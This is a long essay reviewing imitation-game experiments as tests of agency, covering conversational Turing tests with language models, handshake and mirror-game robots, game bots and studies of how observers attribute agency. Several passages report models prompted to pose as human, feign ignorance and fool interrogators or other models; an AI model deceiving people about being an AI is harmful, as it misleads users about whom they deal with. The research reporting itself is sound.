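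A persona is not enough by itself. GPT-4.5 did better than LLaMa with the same persona, and nobody expects ELIZA to sustain a fifteen-minute conversation just by using slang. The model has to understand the questions well enough to answer them in character. Jones and Bergen add that to pass a three-party test, a model must seem more human than half of the real people it is compared with, which they think superficial tricks alone could not achieve. Whether such tricks could be enough depends on what the interrogators notice. The human witnesses had no persona prompt, and Jones and Bergen wonder whether people would have done as well as GPT-4.5 if told to play an introverted 19-year-old.

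In the Finnish study, Segersven and Henttonen tried to limit the researchers' influence on how the model played. They gave it the description of the experiment that the human players had received and asked it to write a prompt for the imitator. They used that prompt in every game, adding only an instruction to match the length of the human's answer. ChatGPT 5.2 could therefore work out what would look human, or at least write suitable instructions when asked. Jones and Bergen had concluded from their tests with a minimal prompt that even strong models could not easily do this. The Finnish result weakens the complaint that models pass only because researchers script them, though the model was also newer and nobody tested it with a minimal prompt in the same games for comparison.

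### What the interrogators went by

Turing imagined interrogators asking about arithmetic, chess and sonnets. In the 2024 study, Jones and Bergen sorted interrogators' reasons for their verdicts and found that 43 per cent concerned linguistic style, such as spelling, capital letters and tone. Another 24 per cent concerned social and emotional qualities, such as humour or personality, and only 10 per cent concerned knowledge or reasoning. Interrogators often judged witnesses to be human because they were informal or made mistakes, and to be machines because they seemed to force a persona.

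The three-party study found much the same. Interrogators made small talk about jobs and daily routines in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. Their most common reasons for their verdicts again concerned style, followed by how smoothly the conversation went. Some said they could just tell. Ignorance was one of the more reliable signs of a real human, because people did not know things that any language model would know. The GPT-4 prompt in the 2024 study had already included an instruction not to be too knowledgeable, especially about languages and maths.

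Even ELIZA's successes fit this pattern. Jones and Bergen found that many of the interrogators who took it for a human did so because it did not behave as they expected an AI to. One did not think an AI would be so rude. ELIZA was built before these expectations about how machines talk had formed.

Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures humanlikeness only indirectly, through how well a witness matches the interrogator's idea of a human and avoids matching their idea of a machine. This explains how a model can beat real people, which would make no sense if the test measured resemblance to them.

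Such ideas often misled the Finnish judges. Segersven and Henttonen classified 178 judgements by the kind of clue the judge used. When judges relied on language, above all on colloquial Finnish, they were wrong significantly more often than right. One judge, for example, took a missing comma and a colloquial word form as signs of a human. Judges did somewhat better when they looked for signs of a personal history or probed for the known weaknesses of language models, but half of them began with language.

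People may fail to tell a machine from a human because the two don't differ, or because they miss the difference. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, designed an experiment to separate these possibilities. People and GPT models read short stories about deception, irony and misunderstanding, and answered questions that required working out what a character was thinking. More than 3,800 human judges then saw pairs of answers, one from a person and one from a model, and had to pick out either the human's or the machine's.

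Zhao and colleagues also trained a simple statistical classifier on features of the answers such as length, typing errors, redundancy and punctuation. It distinguished human answers from GPT-4's with 98 per cent accuracy, and from GPT-5's with 92.5 per cent. The human judges found GPT-5 much harder than GPT-4, and mostly missed the differences that the classifier could still detect. When they had to pick the human's answer from a pair, their sensitivity, on a scale where zero means guessing, was 1.10 if the other answer was GPT-4's and only 0.27 if it was GPT-5's.

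GPT-5 missed much less when Zhao and colleagues made it the judge, with a sensitivity of about 2 in both tasks. GPT-4 had been a poor judge and did worse than chance at finding the human, because it assumed longer answers were human when they usually came from the machine. The same pair of answers can therefore be nearly indistinguishable to one observer and easy for another to tell apart, so calling answers indistinguishable requires specifying the observer. The judges saw single written answers rather than conversations, but there is at least no reason for a live interrogator to be better at noticing punctuation.

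### People taken for machines

Two-party tests measure how often interrogators mistake humans for machines separately from how often machines pass. The rate was 34 per cent in the 2023 test and 33 per cent in the 2024 study. Rathi and colleagues found 29 per cent among students who held the conversations themselves and 27 per cent among those who only read them. So people who are trying to seem human, and whose agency is not in dispute, fail about three times in ten.

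In a three-party test, a machine wins when the interrogator takes the human for the machine. This happened in 479 of 1,023 games, or 47 per cent, across the five-minute studies by Jones and Bergen. The rate depended heavily on the opponent. People lost 73 per cent of their games against GPT-4.5 with its persona and 23 per cent against ELIZA.

People are often mistaken for machines for trivial reasons. In the 2024 study, one interrogator was completely confident that a human witness was an AI because the replies were slow and the witness would not say where they grew up. A reader in the study by Rathi and colleagues was just as sure about another human, because the answers seemed robotic and the person had planned to bring chips and guacamole to a Thanksgiving party with friends.

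Judges in Turing tests were mistaking people for machines before language models. Kevin Warwick and Huma Shah's *Human misidentification in Turing tests* (2015) examines conversations from a 2012 event at Bletchley Park in which judges made this error, known as the confederate effect. Stuart Shieber's *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994) describes an earlier case, from the first contest for the Loebner Prize, an annual Turing test, in 1991. Three judges classified Cynthia Clay, who was answering questions about Shakespeare, as a computer. One of them thought that no human would know so much about him.

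Clay's case shows that expertise can make a person fail the test. Her knowledge counted as evidence that she was a machine, so the test was biased in exactly the way Wong describes. As the last section noted, a convincing case against the test needs someone whom everyone accepts as an agent but who fails the test. Hundreds of human witnesses meet both conditions.

A defender can answer that losing one game is not failing the test, because Turing's criterion concerns the rate of error over many games. Humans as a group cannot fail by that criterion, since any two humans playing against each other would win half their games on average. But Jones and Bergen point out that some people will match an interrogator's expectations better than others do, so one person who played many games might well lose most of them. The published averages do not show whether everybody loses occasionally or some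 people lose nearly always.

The charge of bias concerns people who fail the test. French predicted in 2000 that intelligent people from other cultures, or with certain disabilities, would fail a searching version of it. Good evidence on this is scarce. Jones and Bergen found that interrogators' age, gender, and knowledge of language models had no consistent effect on how well they detected machines, but there seem to be no comparable figures for witnesses who are autistic or writing in a second language.

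Sociologists have come closest, with imitation games in which a member of one community tries to pass as a member of another, and judges from the second community decide who is genuine. Segersven and Henttonen mention earlier work in which second-generation Finnish Somalis, who had grown up in Finland, found it hard to pass as majority Finns. They lacked some of the tacit knowledge by which majority Finns recognise one another, but nobody would conclude that they lacked intelligence or agency. By 2026 ChatGPT could apparently display enough of that knowledge in writing to confuse Finnish judges. The two results come from different experiments and cannot be compared directly, but they suggest that a machine with no claim to membership may pass more easily than a person who has lived in the country all her life.

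A person's chances of passing can also change even if she behaves the same way. Jones and Bergen think that humans pass only two-thirds of the time because people now expect so much of machines. When AI systems were poor at conversation, anyone who could follow one was obviously human. As interrogators come to believe that a machine could write almost anything, they become more likely to think that a machine wrote what they are reading.

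### Flugly

French thought that a well-prepared interrogator could do much better than this. He proposed "subcognitive" questions, which draw on associations that people form without noticing. For example, the interrogator could ask how good "Flugly" is, on a scale from 0 to 10, as the surname of a glamorous film star, as a child's name for a teddy bear, or as the surname of an accountant in a W. C. Fields comedy. The name is invented, so nobody can look up the answer. But English speakers hear "ugly" in it, and perhaps something cuddly, so French expected their ratings to agree fairly well.

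The interrogator would put such questions to a sample of people before the game and note the average ratings. During the game, she would compare each player's ratings with these averages. French held that only something that had experienced the world as we have could reliably match them, since the associations come from a lifetime of seeing, touching and hearing things as well as talking about them.

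He expected some people to fail because the profile comes from a particular population. Somebody who grew up with another language may not hear "ugly" in "Flugly". She would then rate the film star's name quite differently, and her ratings would not distinguish her from a machine. A more searching test of this kind requires a closer match to one kind of human life, so more machines and more humans fail it.

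Peter Turney replied in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions* (2001) that a computer without a body could answer questions like these from statistics about text. If people associate two things, they tend to write about them together. Turney's program sent queries to a search engine that covered about 350 million web pages and compared how often words appeared near each other with how often they appeared at all. The underlying measure, pointwise mutual information, is

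PMI(x, y) = log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))],

where p(x, y) is the probability of finding the two words together and p(x) and p(y) are the probabilities of finding each of them. If the words occur together no more often than chance would predict, the fraction is 1 and the measure is zero. The more often they keep company, the higher it rises. Turney used it to give reasonable answers to a sample of French's own rating questions.

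Turney's program had no human experience of its own, but it used web pages written by people who did. French could still say that the associations come from human experience, and Turney's point was that some of this experience leaves traces in writing that a machine can use. The method does not directly cover an invented name like "Flugly", which should not appear on any web page, although a program could look at similar words. Today's language models process words in fragments and can easily detect the resemblance to "ugly". Their training data probably also includes discussions of French's example, so anyone trying his test on them would need new names.

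The interrogators in these Turing tests did not use his method, because they asked whatever they liked and had no profile to compare the answers with. The results give mixed support to his broader claim that a lack of human experience gives a machine away. In the 2024 study, interrogators who asked about human experiences were right 75 per cent of the time, one of the better results. In the three-party study such questions were among the least effective, and Jones and Bergen suggest that models answer them easily because so much has been written about being in love or feeling the wind on one's face. In Finland, judges who looked for evidence of a body in a physical place did no better than chance. Segersven and Ilkka Arminen have also tested a model on rock climbers. It handled the slang and the facts, but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

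French may have been right that a prepared interrogator can still find differences between people and machines. The classifier that Zhao and colleagues trained works rather like his interrogator, since it learns from a sample of human answers and compares new answers with that sample. But it relied on commas and typing errors, and it would be hard to argue that those reveal a lack of lived experience.

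### Stricter tests, and models as judges

Some researchers think the models have passed only because the tests were lax. In *The Imitation Game According To Turing*, Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025) followed Turing's instructions more closely. They set no time limit and, as a benchmark, ran his original game, in which a man imitates a woman. All but one of their participants correctly identified GPT-4 Turbo as the machine.

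This conflicts with the later results less than it seems to. GPT-4 Turbo is older than GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, and the instructions and participants also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of strictness. Game length alone cannot explain the difference, because GPT-5 passed in 15-minute games and ChatGPT 5.2 passed in games of up to 100 minutes. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that paying interrogators for correct verdicts, recruiting experts, or letting people practise with feedback might change the results. But a stricter test is no fairer to unusual agents, since it only makes their differences easier to spot.

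A more radical change is to replace the human. In May 2026, Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, defined a version in which any program that exchanges messages can be the reference. By an agent they mean only a program of this sort, which is much weaker than being able to act in the sense at issue here. One program, B, serves as the judge. Half the time its partner is another copy of B, and half the time it is a different program, A, with instructions to imitate B. A passes if the probability that B guesses correctly is at most

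1/2 + ε,

where ε is a small margin above chance.

Nine language models played 2,160 of these games. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro fooled the other models 73 per cent of the time and was right 81 per cent of the time as a judge. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was the best imitator, at 91 per cent, but as a judge it was right only 55 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. Ranking the models by the average of the two scores gives broadly the same order as ordinary benchmarks. So passing this version of the test goes with general capability, unlike in the version where GPT-4.5 without a persona scored about as well as ELIZA.

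The work also includes a short proof that bears on the charge of bias. Suppose that every copy of B has a secret password, and that B asks its partner for it. If A tries to pass as B without ever having met a B, it will fail, however capable it is. If A can question a copy of B beforehand, it can ask for the password and then imitate B perfectly. The first failure therefore shows only that A was unfamiliar with B. People have rough equivalents of passwords. The students in San Diego could ask each other about campus lunch spots and the latest slang, and an intelligent visitor would have failed those questions for the same reason as A. Prior contact can help real models too. Gemini's imitation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 went from easy to detect to almost undetectable once Gemini could question a copy of Claude first.

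The verdicts also do not always form a consistent order. With ε set to zero, when A passed as B and B passed as C, A passed as C in just under 60 per cent of cases. A different model judges each time, and one may detect what another misses. This makes it even harder to certify agents step by step.

Models, like people, focus heavily on style. Mitropolsky and colleagues sorted the judges' questions into those about substance, such as maths, logic, science and coding, and those about the partner's identity or manner. Of the games where they found either kind, 88.5 per cent included questions about identity or manner and 62.6 per cent included questions of substance. Only 7.2 per cent relied on substance alone.

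They then tried to control for style in further games between Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one set, the instructions forbade the judges to use any clue from identity or style. In another, they also encouraged difficult questions that would test ability. Most results stayed about the same. The main exceptions came when Claude was the judge, and harder questions moved its results partway back toward the original ones. Style therefore matters for some pairs of models but does not explain the whole pattern. However, telling a judge to ignore style is a weak control, because the judge may still be influenced by it.

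With human judges, a comparable experiment would have a third party rewrite every answer in the same plain style before the interrogator saw it. This would remove GPT-4.5's slang, but it would not have helped Cynthia Clay, because judges mistook her for a machine on the basis of what she knew. Spelling and punctuation are arguably no more relevant to thought than the voice that Turing's teleprinter hid. Removing differences in them would make the test less superficial, but an agent with unfamiliar interests or an unfamiliar way of reasoning would still stand out.

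### What a verdict is worth

The previous section used invented pass rates of 70 per cent for human-like agents and 2 per cent for non-agents. In experiments, people pass close to 70 per cent of the time, but 2 per cent is much too low for non-agents. ELIZA, which hardly anyone would call an agent, passed 22 per cent of the time in 2024.

Suppose an investigator thinks it equally likely that a witness is an agent or not, and assumes that any agent would do as well as the humans in that study. If things that are not agents do as well as ELIZA, one verdict of "human" raises the probability of agency from 0.5 to

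0.67 / (0.67 + 0.22) ≈ 0.75.

If they do as well as GPT-4 did, supposing for the sake of argument that GPT-4 is not an agent, the verdict raises it only to

0.67 / (0.67 + 0.54) ≈ 0.55.

It falls to about 0.46 with the figures for informal GPT-4o and its transcript readers, who recognised real humans 73 per cent of the time. An investigator who doubts that language models are agents should therefore learn almost nothing from a pass, and one who already believes they are doesn't need the test. More games would measure a model's pass rate more precisely, but GPT-4.5's would still be about 73 per cent or about 36 per cent depending on the prompt.

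The experiments establish that some machines can keep up a human-like conversation with a stranger for 15 minutes or more, and can adapt it to a role. Anyone who accepts Turing's step from conversation to thought, and Wong's from thought to agency, will count that as evidence that these machines can act. The failures establish much less, because the interrogators had to say whether their partner was human, not whether it could act. An interrogator may be quite sure that GPT-4.5 is a machine and still believe that it was trying to fool her.

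## Experiments in movement: machines set against living movers

Typed conversation leaves out almost everything that animals do. The second domain Wong suggests is movement, and experimenters have run versions of Turing's game in which the players shake hands, press buttons or swim. The candidate is usually a program, but the reference agent is not always a person.

### Putting the body back

In 1989 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad proposed a Total Turing Test, in which the interrogator no longer uses a teleprinter and can see, hear, touch and smell both candidates as well as talk to them. According to French, Harnad thought that a machine that only exchanges symbols has no contact with the things they refer to, so a typed test misses much of what we call cognition. Harnad later arranged such tests in a hierarchy, with ordinary conversation at level T2 and the Total Turing Test at T3.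 At T4 the candidates must also match in their neural wiring and the growth rate of their fingernails. Harnad held that T3 was the right level.

French saw no reason to make the test harder, because he thought typed questions could already reveal that a machine did not have a human body. He suggested asking both players to press their palms together as if praying, fold down the two middle fingers so that the knuckles touch, and then try to part the other fingertips one pair at a time. People cannot separate their ring fingers in this position, and an engineer building a robot hand would have no reason to copy this quirk. French also imagined finding out where a player's eyes were and flashing letters on the screen, some where a human eye has its blind spot. A human would miss those letters, so a machine that read them all would reveal that it was not human.

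These examples support Wong's charge at least as well as they support French's. Neither stiff ring fingers nor a blind spot is relevant to the ability to act, and the machine in the second example fails because it sees too well. French also imagined an otherwise ordinary man born with eyes on his knees. His answers to questions about long trousers or falling off a bicycle would be unusual enough to expose him, but he would be acting as much as anyone else when he put on trousers.

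The Total Turing Test also excludes anything without a body. Wong sees no reason in principle why an artificial system could not reason and decide without first being able to move, although in humans and other animals movement develops first. If such agents exist, they could not take the test.

The experiments below are much less ambitious than Harnad's test. Each restores one kind of movement and hides the rest of the body, much as Turing hid the voice.

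### Watching without taking part

In some experiments the judges only watch. For *A Turing test for collective motion* (2015), James Herbert-Read, Maksym Romenskyy and David Sumpter built a computer model of a fish school. They matched the simulated schools to real ones in how closely the fish kept together and how well they lined up. Members of the public then played an online game in which they watched real and simulated schools move and had to say which were real. The players could tell them apart even though the schools matched on both measures.

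The biologists wanted to know whether their model was good enough, and the players showed that it was not. But the result would be a poor guide to agency. Even if a better model fooled everyone, it would still consist of points moving by a few rules, and hardly anyone would say that the points had begun to act. A recording of the real fish would do better than any model, because it reproduces their actual movements, but it would not respond to anything.

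A judge who can only watch has trouble telling an agent from a replay because she cannot find out what the movement depends on. In a live interaction, she can do something unexpected and see whether her partner adjusts. This should make live tests better at detecting agency, since a system that acts presumably has to take some account of its surroundings.

### Handshakes through a robot arm

Amir Karniel and his colleagues at Ben-Gurion University chose the handshake because both sides move and feel each other's movement. *Man or Machine?*, a paper by Nisky, Avraham and Karniel (2012) republished in Nautilus, describes their method. The interrogator and another person each hold the stylus of a robotic device. The interrogator feels only vertical forces, which come either from the other person's movements or from a program that can respond to the position of the interrogator's stylus. After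 two handshakes, the interrogator says which felt more human.

In the simplest version, one handshake comes from a person and the other from a program. If *p* is the proportion of trials in which the interrogator prefers the program, the program's grade is

2*p*, up to a maximum of 1.

A program gets the full grade if its handshake is chosen as the more human one half the time. Nisky and colleagues set this maximum because they regard a human handshake as the most human by definition. Conversation experiments have no such maximum, so GPT-4.5 could score higher than the people it imitated.

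Five pairs of volunteers tried three very simple programs this way. One behaved like a spring and another like a spring with a damper, which resists fast movement. The third combined several slow oscillations and pushed the stylus by itself. Interrogators almost always picked the person, so all three programs failed.

The researchers had expected that a comparison this easy would not reveal which program was best, so they also made it harder. In one version they mixed human and computed forces,

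*F* = *αF*(human) + (1 − *α*)*F*(model),

and varied *α*, the human share. In another they compared each program with a human handshake that they had spoiled with varying amounts of noise. Both versions ranked the plain spring as least human, but they disagreed about which of the other two was the most human.

Nisky and colleagues suspect that different interrogators weigh different features. The two spring models move only in response to the interrogator, so they are well synchronised but predictable, and might feel natural to someone who usually leads a handshake. The oscillating program starts movements of its own, so it might suit someone who usually follows but would feel out of step to anyone who tried to lead.

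Responding to a partner and taking the initiative both seem relevant to acting, unlike the ring fingers in French's example. But a judge who looks for these features can also find them in very simple mechanisms that aren't agents. A spring responds, and an oscillator takes the initiative, at least in the sense that it moves before anyone pushes it.

Avraham, Nisky and colleagues tested three more elaborate models in *Toward perceiving robots as humans*. Ben-Gurion University's *A Turing like Handshake Test* summarises the results. Ten interrogators compared each model with human handshakes containing different amounts of noise. A model received a worse grade if more noise was needed before the human handshake seemed no more human than the model's. The two best models were based on tit for tat, which means returning whatever the other side does, and on machine learning. The grade is more informative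 than a pass or fail, but it measures likeness to a human hand, so a clumsy handshake from a person and a skilful one from a machine could receive the same grade.

The handshake researchers also hoped that a precise account of healthy hand movement could help doctors diagnose cerebral palsy and Parkinson's disease by distinguishing it from the movements of people with those conditions. That would be valuable, but it would also make the method a bad test of agency. A patient whose handshake stood out would fail, although she is certainly acting when she holds out her hand, even if her tremor is not something she does.

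An earlier experiment suggests that people can mistake a machine for a human partner and still not work with it as they would with a person. *Calming Effects of Touch in Human, Animal, and Robotic Interaction* describes how Reed and Peshkin gave participants one handle of a two-handled crank and asked them to turn it to a visible target. Another person was present, but a hidden motor did the partner's work. Ten of the 11 participants thought they were working with a human. Nisky and colleagues add that these participants still did not perform as well as two people working together.

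### The mirror game

In the mirror game, an exercise from improvisation and dance therapy, two people try to move as each other's reflection. Knorr, Bremer and colleagues (2025) had 38 people play it in virtual reality for *A dual recurrent neural network model of human-like motion for artificial agents*. Each player faced a standard humanoid avatar whose arm copied either another participant's movements or the output of two neural networks. Both networks had learned from recordings of earlier players, one to follow a partner and the other to continue a movement. Players led, followed or improvised for one or two minutes and then said whether their partner was human.

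The players were right in about 74 per cent of trials. They took the program for a human in 27 per cent of its trials, and took a human for the program in 26 per cent. Two players never made a mistake, and six were wrong more often than right.

With the method of the previous sections, and supposing that the program is not an agent, one verdict of "human" raises the probability that a partner is an agent from 0.5 to

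0.74 / (0.74 + 0.27) ≈ 0.73.

This is about as informative as a verdict that separates people from ELIZA. The opposite verdict lowers the probability to about 0.26. About a quarter of the trials with a human partner ended in that verdict, although the partner was deliberately moving an arm.

The players made fewer mistakes when their own acceleration differed more from their partner's. The program could not keep up with rapid changes of speed. People moved faster as the experiment went on, and Knorr and colleagues think the players were challenging their partner, mostly without realising it. Most could say only that something felt wrong. Challenging the partner in this way was a good way to detect this program, but keeping up with a fast partner depends on physical ability, and many people cannot do it.

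Waving exposed a different weakness. Someone who copies a wave soon realises that it will repeat and anticipates the next stroke, but the program followed every stroke with the same delay, which looked artificial. This is a better reason for doubt, because anticipation is close to some of the capacities that Chai and Railton count towards agency, such as representing the surroundings and planning. A system could still be an agent without recognising a wave, especially if waving meant nothing to it.

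When the program led, its movements were small and participants saw no intention in them. It mostly played out a sequence computed in advance, with only a slight tendency to follow the human. Here the participants had noticed something that matters for agency, since a partner that hardly responds is little different from a recording. But they did not notice such things reliably. When they improvised with the program, they did most of the leading, yet they reported that the two sides had led about equally.

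### Timing, gaze and aim

The humanoid robot iCub did better in a task with much less movement. Francesca Ciardo, Davide De Tommaso and Agnieszka Wykowska (2022) report the experiment in *Human-like behavioral variability blurs the distinction between a human and a machine in a nonverbal Turing test*. Participants sat beside the robot and shared a button-pressing task with it. Sometimes a second participant in another room controlled the robot's presses, and sometimes a program did. Participants recognised the human-controlled robot more often than chance, but they could not reliably recognise the program, so the program passed the test.

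The program's response times fell within the human range but were not distributed the way human times are. People are never perfectly regular, so a robot that always responded after the same interval would presumably have been easier to identify. Human timing varies partly because nerves and muscles are noisy, and a button press can be an action without the person choosing that variation. Adding random delays to a robot makes it more like a person, but it is hard to see how that could make it more of an agent.

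Game programmers have made similar adjustments. In the BotPrize, a contest for computer-controlled characters in the shooting game *Unreal Tournament 2004*, human players, programs and judges fight each other, and the judges mark each opponent as human or machine. In 2012 the judges marked the two winning programs as human about 52 per cent of the time, and the human players about 40 per cent. One winner, MirrorBot, imitated the behaviour of the players it met. The other, UT², replayed recorded human movements to get around the map, and its designers had developed its fighting behaviour under limits on how accurately it could aim. Perfect aim would have helped it fight but made it easier to identify as a machine, just as quick, correct arithmetic would have exposed Turing's machine.

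Machines can seem more human than people in movement as well as in conversation. The BotPrize judges interacted with their opponents, but imitation could still fool them. MirrorBot could imitate the judges themselves, so a judge looking for human movement might have been seeing a copy of her own.

Ulrich Pfeiffer and colleagues used no human reference at all in *A Non-Verbal Turing Test* (2011). Participants looked at objects on a screen while an animated face either followed their gaze or looked elsewhere. They believed that another person sometimes controlled the face and had to judge when, but a program always controlled it. The experimenters varied how often the face followed the participant's gaze and what they told participants about the supposed person.

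When participants thought that this person knew nothing about the task, they judged the face to be human more often the more it followed their gaze. When they expected a cooperative partner, their judgement depended on how consistently the face responded, whether it looked the same way or away. When they expected a competitor, neither feature determined their judgement. The same eye movements could therefore make the program seem more or less human, depending on what participants believed about a person who was not there.

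The consistency that participants looked for in a cooperative partner is relevant to agency because it shows that the face's behaviour depends on theirs. Following someone's gaze is a narrower requirement, since a person who deliberately looks the other way is also acting, and her behaviour depends just as closely on her partner's.

### Meeting on a line

Malika Auvray, Charles Lenay and John Stewart (2009) went further in *Perceptual interactions in a minimalist virtual environment* and removed almost every cue except responsiveness. Two blindfolded people in different places each moved a cursor along a line with a computer mouse. Whenever a cursor touched something, its owner felt a tap on the finger. Each participant could meet three things on the line: the other person's cursor, a stationary object, and a "lure" that followed the other person's cursor at a fixed distance. The participants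 had to click when they thought they had met the other person.

The lure moved exactly as a human did because the other participant was moving it. The only difference was that the other participant felt nothing when someone touched the lure. A judge watching a recording of the cursor and its lure could have used only the distance between them to tell which was which. Yet about 66 per cent of the clicks came when a participant had met the other's cursor, compared with about 23 per cent at the lure and 11 per cent at the stationary object.

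Neither participant on their own could reliably tell their partner's cursor from the lure. They did well because their interaction made them meet the cursor much more often than the lure. When they did meet the lure, they clicked at least as readily. When two cursors crossed, both people felt a tap and turned back, so they kept meeting. Someone who turned back to find the lure was less likely to meet it again, because the other person had felt nothing and moved on.

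Barone, Bedia and Gomila (2020) build on this idea in *A Minimal Turing Test*. They propose that people detect a live partner when what they feel and what they do come to depend on each other within a very short time, so that each side's movement seems to respond to the other's. On this view, the sign of a live partner is the relation between two movers, which a test cannot reproduce if the judge only watches.

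Testing for live interaction improves on testing for resemblance, because a partner can respond without moving like a human. It could be much slower, or follow a strange path, and still turn back when touched. But people would miss the response if the partner were slow enough, so the human sense of timing limits who can take part. Although live interaction rules out the recording and the lure, the test is still easy to pass, because something as simple as a spring can be responsive. A few lines of code that reverse the cursor after every contact would keep an encounter going, and few people would call that program an agent.

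### An animal as the reference agent

None of these experiments would be much use for testing a machine meant to behave like an animal. In *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (2023), Anthony Zador and colleagues propose an embodied Turing test for such machines. A robotic or simulated animal passes if its behaviour is indistinguishable from that of its living counterpart. Their example is an artificial beaver that has to build a dam. They wrote that no AI system was close to passing, although language models had already made substantial progress on Turing's original test.

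The proposal removes the assumption that language is the pinnacle of intelligence. Zador and colleagues intend it as a grand challenge for AI research, to encourage people to build machines with the bodily skills of animals. They do not offer it as a test of agency, but it could easily serve as one of the tests in Wong's series. A beaver's agency is less disputed than a bacterium's, which depends on whether a single cell's movements can be actions at all. A machine that could neither talk nor shake hands might also pass this test.

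Changing the reference agent also changes which differences count against the candidate. If the reference is a beaver, slow typing and a poor knowledge of slang no longer matter, but gnawing does. A machine that built a sound dam but carried the logs in a gripper would be distinguishable from a beaver at once, even though the gripper is irrelevant to whether it can build a dam. The test would be of building as beavers do it, just as French's seagull test was of flying as Nordic seagulls do it, so even a real squirrel would fail.

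It is also unclear who should judge. The fish experiment used members of the public, who presumably know much less about fish than about people, and they still beat chance. A zoologist with measuring equipment would detect far more differences between an artificial beaver and a real one. A more expert judge therefore makes the test harder to pass, though few of those differences might bear on whether the machine was acting. Judges also cannot draw on knowing what it is like to be a beaver, as they can when the reference agent is a person.

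### Likeness, attribution and the robot's own predictions

In *Building a robotic self*, Butz, Hafner and Lanillos (2026) object that Turing's original test is subjective. They conclude that it measured whether people attribute intelligence to a machine, or rather how human-like the machine seems to them. They consider versions based on movement better suited to measuring agency, but reach the same conclusion about them. A machine's appearance, its movement and people's tendency to see human qualities in other things can all lead people to attribute agency to it.

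The experiments support this. In the gaze study, changing what participants believed about their partner changed their verdict. In the mirror game, players liked their partner more when they thought it was human, even if it was the program, although liking it may also have led them to think it was human. Jones and Bergen found something comparable in conversation, where giving a failing model a persona could make it pass.

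Most of these experiments, however, measured how human a machine seemed, not whether people attributed agency to it. Participants judged which partner was human, or more human. A player who correctly identified the iCub's program was not asked whether the robot was acting as an agent. Experimenters could ask that instead, and a strange but obviously purposeful machine might then do well. They would also have to account for people seeing agency where there is none, as they do even with simple moving shapes.

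Butz and colleagues propose to link behavioural tests with measures of what goes on inside the machine, such as how well a robot predicts what it will sense when it moves. This measure doesn't depend on an onlooker finding the robot human-like. In one experiment they describe, a robot learned how its motor commands changed what its camera saw in a mirror. Its predictions were accurate when it faced its reflection, but the errors grew when it faced another robot or a person, so it could tell its own movement from somebody else's.

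Some of the internal measures still depend on a comparison with people. Butz and colleagues discuss the rubber hand illusion, in which someone strokes a rubber hand in front of a person and her own hidden hand at the same time. She begins to feel that the rubber hand is hers, and misjudges the position of her real hand. Researchers have reproduced this error in a robot and compared its size with the human one. But people make the error because their vision is usually more precise than their sense of where their limbs are, and Butz and colleagues note that robots typically sense their limb positions more precisely than they see. A robot that relied on accurate joint sensors might not make the error, so it would fail a test that used the illusion as a criterion because it located its hand correctly.

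They also suggest a task that depends less on resemblance. A machine with a poor sense of its own posture sees three arms on a screen, two of them fake, and a hammer appears above one. It can raise a finger, see which arm moves, and pull its own arm away if the hammer is over it. The judge checks whether the machine finds out which arm is its own and uses the answer, not whether a person would have moved the finger in the same way. A machine that already knew which arm was its own could move it out of danger without testing a finger first.

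## Experiments on observers: what makes something look like an agent

Nearly all the tests in the last two sections relied on people to judge who or what they were dealing with. Psychologists have studied such judgements since the 1940s, mostly by showing people moving shapes. Their work helps explain which candidates observers are likely to favour or overlook.

### Fighting triangles

In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of about two and a half minutes in which two triangles and a disc move in and around a rectangle. According to *When shapes are more than shapes*, viewers tended to see living beings rather than geometry, and if one triangle vibrated close to another, they saw a fight. In 2020, Ratajska and colleagues made films of only 13 to 23 seconds with a wider range of plots, and the simple shapes could still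 convey a story. *Revisiting the Heider and Simmel experiment for social meaning attribution* compares an ordinary screen with a virtual-reality headset, and people wearing the headset seem to have formed stronger emotional connections with the shapes.

None of these viewers could have confused a triangle with a person, so something can look like an agent without looking human.

The viewers may not have been making a mistake. Someone who thinks the big triangle is bullying the small one may just be following a story, as she would with any cartoon, without believing that triangles have intentions. The movements also came from real agents, Heider and Simmel, who planned them. A viewer who sees purpose in the film is therefore wrong only if she thinks the purpose belongs to the triangle.

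Later researchers tried to separate the cues. *Timescale Bias in the Attribution of Mind* (Morewedge, Preston and Wegner, 2007) reviews evidence that a shape can look alive to infants and adults just by changing direction or the way it moves when nothing has pushed it. But looking alive may not be enough to look like an agent. *Chimpanzees attribute agency to virtual animals, but not to self-propelled shapes* (Rapport Munro, Allritz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two and reserves "agent" for things with mental states, which is stricter than being able to act. According to its review, people treat an unfamiliar object as an agent if it seems to control what it does, for example by heading for one of two targets, going round an obstacle, or responding to another object's movements or signals. A chase usually combines several of these cues, since the pursuer sticks to one target and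 turns whenever the target turns.

Moving under its own power is not enough to make something look like an agent, although early theories held that it was. Neither children nor adults treat an unfamiliar object as an intentional agent if it moves by itself but at random. Infants treat a featureless object that heads for a goal as an agent, but not if it is attached to a rod that extends out of view, presumably because something at the other end could be moving it. A face, limbs or fur can also be enough to make something look like an agent.

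One common explanation for seeing agents too readily is that the two possible mistakes have very different costs. Macrine (2026), in *The Embodied Hijack*, summarises the argument: an ancestor who took the wind for a predator lost a little energy, while one who took a predator for the wind might have died. Suppose that an animal is behind a rustling bush with probability *p*, that ignoring a real animal costs *M*, and that running from nothing costs *F*. Running is the better policy if

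*pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*, which means *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If *M* is 99 times as large as *F*, running is the better choice whenever the probability is above 1 per cent, even though most of those alarms may be false.

An observer with such a low threshold will pass many things that are not agents, so a pass is weaker evidence of agency. She may still miss real agents, because a low threshold helps only when a candidate's behaviour gives her some cue, and the next experiments suggest that people notice the cues best at a certain speed.

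### Moving at a human pace

Daniel Dennett suggested in 1996 that people see minds most readily in things that move at about human speed. Morewedge and colleagues tested this in four studies. In the first, people rated things such as sloths, wolves, hummingbirds and rocks on how fast they move and how much they seem to have a mind. The more a thing's speed differed from a human's, the less mind people saw in it. The animals' brain weights did not predict the ratings. Because people already have many other beliefs about these things, the later studies varied speed directly.

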